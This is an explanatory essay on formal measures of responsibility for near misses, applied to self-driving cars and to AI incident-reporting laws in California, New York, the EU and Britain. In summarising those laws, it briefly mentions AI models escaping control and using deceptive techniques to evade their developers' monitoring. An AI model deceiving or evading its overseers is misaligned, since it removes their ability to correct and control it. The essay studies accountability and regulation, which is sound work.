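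The order in which agents decide can remove a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a salsa team of Ann, Bob and Charles that has to present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume, but they forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours and are disqualified. None of them had a choice that guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap.

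If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, and each sees the earlier choices, Bob and Charles can each match Ann. Both are then responsible if the team is disqualified, which closes the responsibility gap but diffuses responsibility between them. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a disqualification. Priority rules at road junctions work similarly by settling who has to respond to whom.

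Having agents decide in sequence does not always make one of them responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner, who is innocent, is executed. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board, so neither is responsible. Having the governor decide first would only swap their roles.

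Naumov and Tao show that a procedure for making yes-or-no decisions with perfect information has no such gap, whichever way the decision goes, if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent can force either result alone. A dean who may decide a matter or pass it to a committee is such a dictator, and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. The rule that two officers must turn their keys together to launch a missile is not an elected dictatorship. Neither officer can guarantee a launch, so if one refuses a legitimate order, nobody is individually responsible for the failure to launch. This gap is a consequence of the rule's purpose, which is to prevent any officer from being able to launch the missile alone.

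### Responsibility for the gap

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2026) suggests a way to find someone responsible without giving anyone more power. An agent is second-order responsible if nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense but the agent could have guaranteed that this would not happen. The clemency board is second-order responsible because, if it had supported the prisoner, the governor would have had the final say and would have been responsible for an execution. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for a second-order gap, and so on.

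For example, three factories, A, B and C, decide in turn whether to dump waste in a river, and any one load is enough to kill the fish. If only C dumps, C is responsible in the ordinary sense. If B dumps after A has refrained, B is second-order responsible, because if B had refrained, C alone would have decided whether the fish died. If A dumps, A is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that with n agents who each act once, in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower if the agents could have avoided the bad outcome.

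They contrast this with group responsibility. If A refrains and B and C both dump, B and C are responsible as a pair under the minimality condition and can blame each other, but only B is second-order responsible. Higher-order responsibility does not always fall on one agent, however. Suppose two loads are needed to kill the fish and all three factories dump. No factory alone could have guaranteed the fish's survival. By refraining, either A or B could have ensured that somebody would be responsible in the ordinary sense if the fish died, so both are second-order responsible.

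Deciding whether a procedure has gaps is hard when a compact logical formula describes the procedure. Jiang and Naumov classify the problem by the number of alternating layers of "for all" and "there is", starting with "for all", needed to state it. Stating that a procedure has no ordinary gap takes three layers, and stating that responsibility up to order d closes every gap takes 2d + 1. Both problems are complete for their class, meaning they are as hard as any problem with that number of layers. Jiang and Naumov also show that checking for diffusion takes only two layers, as does checking for gaps and diffusion together, even though checking for gaps alone takes more.

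### From outcomes to risks

These theories contain no probabilities and assign responsibility only if the bad outcome occurs. They can still be applied to risk if one treats "the risk is above α" as the bad outcome. Each combination of choices at the junction determines the risk of a crash, so a limit on risk is a rule about which combinations are acceptable.

At α = .15 both cars must brake, which gives this case the same structure as the clemency case. Suppose that car 1 decides first, car 2 sees its choice, and neither brakes. Neither car is responsible in the ordinary sense, but car 1 is second-order responsible, because if it had braked, car 2's choice would have determined whether the limit was met. If car 2 decides first, it is second-order responsible instead. These results hold whether or not the cars crash. At α = .10, however, no combination of choices meets the limit, so the theorem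 does not apply and neither car is responsible at any order.

The translation also fails if a chance event occurs between decisions, for example if car 2 can see whether car 1 is sliding before it chooses. If the snow were added to the model as another agent, some agent would always be responsible, but that agent might be the snow rather than a car.

### Narrowing another agent's options

Another approach measures how much one agent reduces the options available to another. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for agents moving on a grid. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extended it to continuous movement, where an agent's options are a range of accelerations.

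The effect of agent i on agent j is

(V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected.

V_actual is the amount of j's options that would avoid a collision, given what everyone else did. V_expected is what that amount would have been if i had made the move that social or legal norms expect, called the *move de rigueur*. The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. A positive result means i was "assertive" towards j, and a negative result means it was "courteous".

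In a corridor of the grid version, the expected move is to stay put, but agent 1 steps towards agent 2. This cuts agent 2's safe moves from 6 to 5, so agent 1 scores 1/6, or about .17. The score is the same whether agent 2 steps away and they miss each other or steps forward and they collide.

The 2025 paper explicitly applies the measure to near misses. In its example, one agent closes in on another from behind while a third cuts across in front. The agent behind scores .2 and the agent in front scores .1 for their effect on the agent in the middle. These scores are the same whether the middle agent brakes and is hit from behind, accelerates hard and hits the agent in front, or accelerates gently and avoids a collision.

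Because the measure depends on context, its verdicts can be surprising. An agent that slows down while crossing another's path can count as assertive, because it blocks the way for longer, and one that speeds up can count as courteous. An agent that makes the expected move always scores 0 for its effect on others, however little room it leaves them, which means that much of the moral judgement lies in deciding what to expect.

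The measure would work at the junction on a dry road, where braking always succeeds. If both cars are expected to brake and car 1 drives on, car 2 has one safe option instead of two, and car 1 scores .5 even if car 2 stops in time. To apply the measure in the snow, someone must first decide whether braking with a .6 chance of sliding counts as a safe option. The measure counts options that avoid a collision, not probabilities, so a high score does not necessarily mean the danger was great. George and colleagues acknowledge that it also ignores what agents knew and intended. They suggest using it to pick out scenes from traffic records for experts to examine, which seems sensible.

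Scoring each agent separately fails when several agents jointly trap another. Suppose two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, leaving it no safe move. Each of the two scores 0, because the other would have hit the third anyway. George and colleagues recommend a measure of group responsibility for such cases.

### Many agents who each add a little

The same problem arises on a larger scale when many agents contribute to one risk. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) proposes measuring negligence by taking the risk an agent took in each choice, subtracting the smallest risk available, and adding up the differences. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) applies a similar measure to climate action. Under these measures, an agent who always takes the safest option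 gets no blame, but there can be harms for which nobody is responsible. The 2021 paper suggests that where agents need to coordinate, any reasonable measure must either leave such gaps or assign responsibility that agents could not avoid.

Two drivers meet head-on on a narrow track and can pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. Neither side is safer in advance, so if they choose differently and crash, neither driver took an excess risk, and there is a gap in blame. Mu and Najib's division closes the gap by giving each driver a blame of .5, but neither driver had a choice that was sure to avoid that blame.

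The negligence score for a choice can also depend on whether an agent is assessed alone or as part of a group. In an example from *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021), an agent that chooses to ignore something instead of testing it scores 1 when assessed alone, but a pair that includes the agent scores 0 for the same choice, presumably because the other member could still have prevented the harm.

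Suppose 1,000 factories each release a little waste, and each release adds .0002 to the risk that the fish in a river die. The total risk is .20. Let α be .05, which allows 250 releases.

| Method | Verdict if all 1,000 factories release waste |
|---|---|
| Threshold definition | No factory is responsible alone, but every group of 750 is |
| Higher-order responsibility, with factories deciding in turn | The first 251 are each responsible, at order 750 |
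| Resp-min | Every factory is responsible alone, and so are many groups |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Each factory scores .0002, before any discount for cost |
| Mu and Najib | Each factory's share is .0002, and the shares sum to .20 |

The threshold definition and higher-order responsibility are of little practical use here. The number of groups of 750 has more than 240 digits, and few people would know how to interpret responsibility at order 750.

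Resp-min seems to do better, but its verdict is fragile. Each factory is individually responsible because it could have brought the risk below .20 by refraining. If one factory does refrain, the risk is .1998, and no other factory could have *guaranteed* a lower risk by refraining too, because the first might have released its waste after all. The others are then no longer individually responsible, although pairs of factories still are. The original verdict also no longer holds if the model rounds risks to the nearest hundredth.

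Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure and Mu and Najib's agree in this case because every release adds the same amount of risk. They differ if the harm has a tipping point. Suppose the fish are certain to die once 500 factories release waste, and all 1,000 do. No factory could have saved the fish by refraining alone, so each scores 0 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure if it knew what the others would do. Under Mu and Najib's division, each factory's share is .001, and the shares sum to 1. That share is far too small to justify prosecuting anyone for endangerment, but a regulator could use it to set a charge for each release.

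## Holding autonomous systems and their makers to account for near misses

Regulators can charge a factory for the risk it adds to a river, but they cannot fine a self-driving car. Assessing a near miss involving a machine means deciding how bad the machine's choice was and which person or company is accountable for it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure uses only the probabilities and costs of the available options, so it can grade a self-driving car's decision to speed up in the same way as a human driver's. Using the measure doesn't require believing that the car deserves blame. Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers deny that AI systems can be morally responsible, usually because the systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act from their own reasons. Legal scholars mostly oppose making current systems legal persons. People who accept these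 views can still use the score as they would use a brake test, to find out what needs repair.

An assessor cannot answer the second question from the score, because a machine's choice may be better or worse than the human decisions behind it. The car sent out into the snow without working brakes scores 0, because it had no safer option. A car with careful makers may still make a terrible choice, and get a high score, because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The assessor therefore has to grade the human decisions separately. The same formula works for these, with "release the software" or "keep the fleet running" as the action, and waiting, testing more or restricting where the cars drive as the alternatives.

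### A gap or an abundance?

Many philosophers worry that nobody can properly answer for what the most capable systems do. Kiener (2024) sets out their argument in *AI and Responsibility*. Moral responsibility for a harm requires control over what happened and some ability to foresee it. The best-performing systems, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to control and understand. So when one harms somebody, there may be no one who meets both conditions. This responsibility gap differs from the one Naumov and Tao study in groups.

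The argument is weaker if people have to answer for a risk instead of a harm. A developer usually can't foresee which pedestrian a car will endanger, or on which street. But a developer with good test results knows roughly how often the car makes dangerous mistakes, and decides whether to release it. That is enough foresight to hold the developer to account if the charge is that the rate was too high. A gap remains for kinds of fault that nobody could reasonably have thought to test for.

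Kiener argues that AI creates the opposite problem, an abundance of responsible people. He means responsibility in the sense of *answerability*, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through bad luck alone, would show disrespect to the family if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. He therefore owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

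In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the software accelerates, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash. Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. A real case would also involve testers, compliance officers, interface designers and safety consultants, and Kiener would hold all of them answerable if they contributed.

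Like Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. Mu and Najib's measure, however, divides responsibility into shares that add up to the avoidable risk. The two views are compatible if they concern different things. Answerability is all or nothing, so a regulator could require everyone involved to explain themselves and then use the shares to set penalties.

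Kiener describes a dilemma that arises when many people are responsible. Holding all of them answerable is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust.

Suppose Carol's and Dan's car skids but stops just short of a pedestrian, who never notices. Kiener's condition requires that they caused a harm, so it does not apply. He offers it only as a sufficient condition, and remarks in a note that anyone who drops the causation requirement may find even more people responsible, including some outside the causal chain. But his argument for answerability also depends on what the driver owes the victim's family, and this pedestrian doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Someone else, such as a regulator, would have to ask on her behalf. The practical side of the dilemma is also worse, because near misses are usually far more common than accidents.

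The gap view has a related difficulty. Kiener points out that a gap consists of both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. People feel that need strongly when a child has died but may not feel it at all when nobody was hurt, so a gap can persist without anyone objecting.

Legislators can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who will be answerable. Kiener thinks that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, and that holding such a volunteer answerable is not unjust. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* similarly requires every authorised vehicle to have, at all times, an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. The government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that authorisation changes who is legally responsible for the vehicle's behaviour. Without such a rule, there may be no one to hold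 responsible for even a simple traffic offence. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to.

### Which reporting rules cover events without harm?

Regulators can only ask about near misses they have heard of, so the definitions in reporting rules matter a great deal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as all events that "did or could have caused harm". Official definitions are often narrower.

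The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Its report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be damage to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights. An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and the report classes near misses as hazards.

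The hazard definition doesn't specify a level of probability or compare the event with safer options. If software had driven both of Alice's possible journeys home, each could plausibly have led to a crash, so both might count as hazards. That is fine for collecting data, but calling an event a hazard doesn't imply that anyone was at fault. The definitions also don't require anyone to report. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's incident monitor draws on publicly available sources, which are unlikely to include a near miss that nobody noticed.

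California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, does impose a duty to report. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
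- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.

Only the last kind can occur without harm. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The word "increased" suggests a comparison with a baseline, as in Resp-up, but the law doesn't define the baseline.

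The duty to report critical safety incidents leaves out some serious near misses. If thieves copy a model's weights and the police recover them before anyone is hurt, the developer need not report the theft. It also need not report a model that escapes its control but is stopped before anyone is hurt, unless the model used deception.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as printed by the New York State Senate, has the same four categories. An earlier version covered more near misses. According to the National Law Review, it required developers to disclose events including theft of weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a model. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment replacing this version brought several definitions into line with California's.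 The amendment takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A rights violation can therefore qualify without physical injury, but a car narrowly missing a pedestrian does not. Providers of high-risk systems must also tell the authorities when they learn that a system presents a risk, a separate duty that partly covers near misses.

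Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving their most advanced models, including the theft of weights. When they report a serious incident, they should also include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The British Act covers more near misses than any of these. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Under the Act, assessors must assume that they can prove nothing about that imaginary person's state of mind. An infraction can therefore be based on dangerous driving, which depends on how a competent driver would have driven, but not on offences that require proof of intention or recklessness.

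An infraction is enough for the government to order changes, fine the responsible company or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. It can also order the company to compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or "annoyance". A pedestrian who had to jump out of the way might therefore receive compensation, but one who didn't notice the danger would not.

| Rule | Is a raised risk enough? | Who must report, and when | What can follow |
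|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | no | nobody | data for governments |
| OECD hazard | yes, if harm was plausible | nobody | data for governments |
| California's SB 53 | only if a model deceives its developer | frontier developers, within 15 days | state review; fines of up to $1 million for large developers that fail to report |
| New York's RAISE Act | only if a model deceives its developer | frontier developers, within 72 hours | state review; fines for large developers that fail to report, up to $1 million at first and $3 million for later violations |
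| EU serious incident | no, though a breach of rights counts without injury | providers of high-risk systems, normally within 15 days | investigation and corrective measures |
| EU code of practice | for serious cybersecurity breaches | companies that signed, within five days of learning of a breach | review by the EU's AI Office |
| British traffic infraction | yes, if a human driver would have committed an offence | depends on regulations | orders, fines, loss of authorisation |

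In both American states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so a person put at risk by a near miss is unlikely to learn of it that way.

The American fines are for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself. But both states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, whether or not anyone is harmed. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, so in effect the developer chooses its own α. This favours developers that set themselves a low standard, because it is harder to catch them breaking it. CARGO's reference policy has the same effect, because it depends on a vehicle's own habits.

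The British Act also limits risk without setting a numerical threshold. A vehicle qualifies for authorisation only if it can travel to "an acceptably safe standard" and with "an acceptably low risk" of infractions. The government must write safety principles aimed at making vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The official text still marks this part of the Act as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, covers sanctions and incident investigations, among other topics.

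Outcome luck affects the penalty even here. A company that withholds or falsifies information relevant to safety commits an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody. Two companies could hide the same test result and face very different maximum sentences because somebody was killed or seriously injured in only one of the cases.

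### Two cases without injuries

American vehicle-safety law lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) seek a recall for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if no accident has happened. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off and had its lights flashing and stop arm extended. News media showed a video of this, and in October NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles.

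The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district reported further violations afterwards. In December Waymo issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles over the problem, changing their software without taking them off the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo said nobody had been injured.

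An earlier case involved a driver-assistance system, which a human has to supervise. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could let them drive slowly through some junctions with stop signs on every side without stopping. Tesla had designed the feature to do this. It told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries, and it disabled the feature after meeting the agency.

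On R1, nobody was responsible for an injury in either case, because nobody was injured. NHTSA could still act because its legal standard concerns risk. But its compulsory reporting scheme for automated vehicles covers crashes, so the regulator did not learn of the school-bus problem that way. It relied on a video in the news and on a school district that kept count of the incidents. A similar fault that endangered people on a quiet street at night might have gone unreported.

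The company's decision needs a separate assessment because small risks add up over many passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each illegal pass has a .0001 chance of hitting a child and that stopping would remove the risk. Ignoring costs, each car's choice then scores .0001 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, well within a limit of α = .02. If the company knows about the fault and expects 1,000 more illegal passes before it can repair it, the chance of hitting at least one child is 1 − .9999^1000, or about .095. That is the company's score for keeping the cars on the road during school runs, before any discount for cost, and it is far over the limit. The Austin district had asked Waymo to suspend service at those times.

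### Reporting without blame

A well-known argument for not blaming people who report near misses comes from aviation. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance to descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

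The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, does not use the reports to punish people unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule by mistake, if they reported it within ten days and have not been found in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not apply if the event involved an accident, a crime or a lack of competence.

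The waiver depends partly on luck. A pilot who strays onto a runway by mistake can qualify if they narrowly miss another aircraft, but not if they hit it. The scheme is lenient towards lucky pilots because they have information that might save others, and because an accident will be investigated anyway.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They distinguish losses from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss but have not yet done so. They want organisations to examine themselves critically after near misses, and they argue that investigators should generally assume that the people running a system acted in good faith on the information they had. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so looking for a culprit may distract from the design that made the accident possible. They also warn of cultures of "no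 bad news". Some engineers and managers knew about the weak seals that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but the organisation did not act on the danger.

Avoiding blame can go too far. Porter and colleagues describe NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. They object that nobody can understand how an injury came about without talking about causes, and that causing something does not imply being to blame for it.

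The more serious objection is that a promise not to punish weakens deterrence. Suppose a company would pay a penalty *R* if it reported a near miss and *C* if it concealed one and got caught, which happens with probability *q*. If it cares only about money, it will report when *R* is less than *q* × *C*. If reporting and concealment carry the same penalty, it will conceal the near miss unless it is certain to be caught. A regulator can lower *R*, as the FAA does, but a company that pays nothing for reported near misses has less reason to prevent them. The regulator could instead raise *C* or *q*. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and it applies only to companies that had annual revenues of over $500 million.

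Leniency also suits pilots better than companies. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful even without a penalty because they sit in the aircraft they endanger, while a company's managers are rarely at risk from its cars. Software doesn't hide mistakes out of fear of punishment, so a regulator who can demand the logs has less need to offer it leniency, although the engineers who read those logs may still stay silent.

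This suggests protecting individuals who report while keeping sanctions for the company. California's law does some of this. It bars a developer from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employees need reasonable cause for the report, but they are protected even if no harm has occurred.

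The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates learning from blame by giving them to different officials. Inspectors may examine any incident that "causes or has the potential to cause damage to a person or property". Their purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. Their reports may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame but may not express an opinion on it, and the Act restricts how they can share what they learn. Other officials decide on fines and authorisations. This seems a better model for companies than a general amnesty, though it will work only if employees trust that the separation is real.

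### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a different deterrent in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ordinary damages cannot make a developer pay for the worst risks, because a developer whose AI system killed millions of people could not afford to compensate the survivors, and there might be no working court to order it to. A developer that expects never to pay for such a disaster has too little financial reason to prevent it.

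Weil proposes that if a system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, and the same conduct could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either. He also supports compulsory insurance and strict liability for the most dangerous development.

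Suppose, as a simplified example, that releasing a model carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million. It also carries a one-in-100 chance of a minor accident that costs $1 million and reveals the danger. To make the developer bear the whole expected loss from catastrophe, a court would have to award $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion in punitive damages after a minor accident. Developers would then pay an average of $100 million per release in punitive damages.

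Weil's proposal resembles Lewis's penal lottery. Two developers may take the same risk, but only the one that has a minor accident pays damages. This unfairness is less of a problem for Weil than for someone who wants damages to match blame, because his aim is to deter, and deterrence depends more on the expected payment than on whether both developers pay the same.

The US Constitution presents a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be lawful. In the example the ratio is 10,000 to one. Defenders of such an award can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a large award partly because of the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant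 directly for harming people who are not parties to the case, and that group would include nearly everyone killed by a catastrophe.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were one in a million, the correct award would be $1 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Weil can reply that ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is probably a worse error. This is a good argument against charging nothing, but it does not help a jury choose between $1 billion and $10 billion.

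The proposal's main limitation is that it needs an injured plaintiff. It would not have applied to the school buses, since nobody was hurt, and it would never make a developer pay before its system caused a catastrophe without warning. Weil's damages cover the part of a risk that did not materialise, but only when another part did. A regulator would still have to act on near misses in which no harm occurred.

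### What an operator would have to record

None of the incident reports described above would let an investigator apply a formal definition of responsibility. California's reporting form, for example, has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, but it need not include the available options or the risk of each.

| Definition | What the records must show |
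|---|---|
| R1 to R3 | what happened, and which outcomes each group could have prevented for certain |
| Fixed limit, T1 to T3 | the risk of the choice, the lowest risk each group could have guaranteed, and α |
| Resp-min | the risk of each option, and who knew which options were safer |
| Resp-up | the risk just before the choice, the risk after it, and who knew how to prevent a rise |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | the probability of harm and the cost for each option |
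| Mu and Najib | the lowest achievable risk for every combination of parties whose actual choices are held fixed |

The number of estimates in the last row grows quickly as participants are added. Carol and Dan's case has six kinds of participant (software engineers, testers, compliance officers, users, interface designers and safety consultants), which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, each needing its own estimate. An investigator could make this manageable by grouping people into two or three companies, but could then no longer tell who did what within each company.

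Besides the logs, an investigator judging the people behind an autonomous vehicle needs to know who approved the software, which test results they had seen, what they could have done instead and when they learned of earlier near misses. Kroll and colleagues call for processes that let investigators trace both requirements and responsibilities through an organisation. The organisation has to record this information before the event, because people who reconstruct their reasons afterwards are subject to hindsight bias.

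There is no public evidence that any regulator or company uses T1 to T3, Resp-min, Resp-up, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score, or Mu and Najib's shares to decide who is accountable for a near miss. The closest method in use is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye builds into its driving systems, where it limits what a car does next rather than determining who is to blame afterwards.
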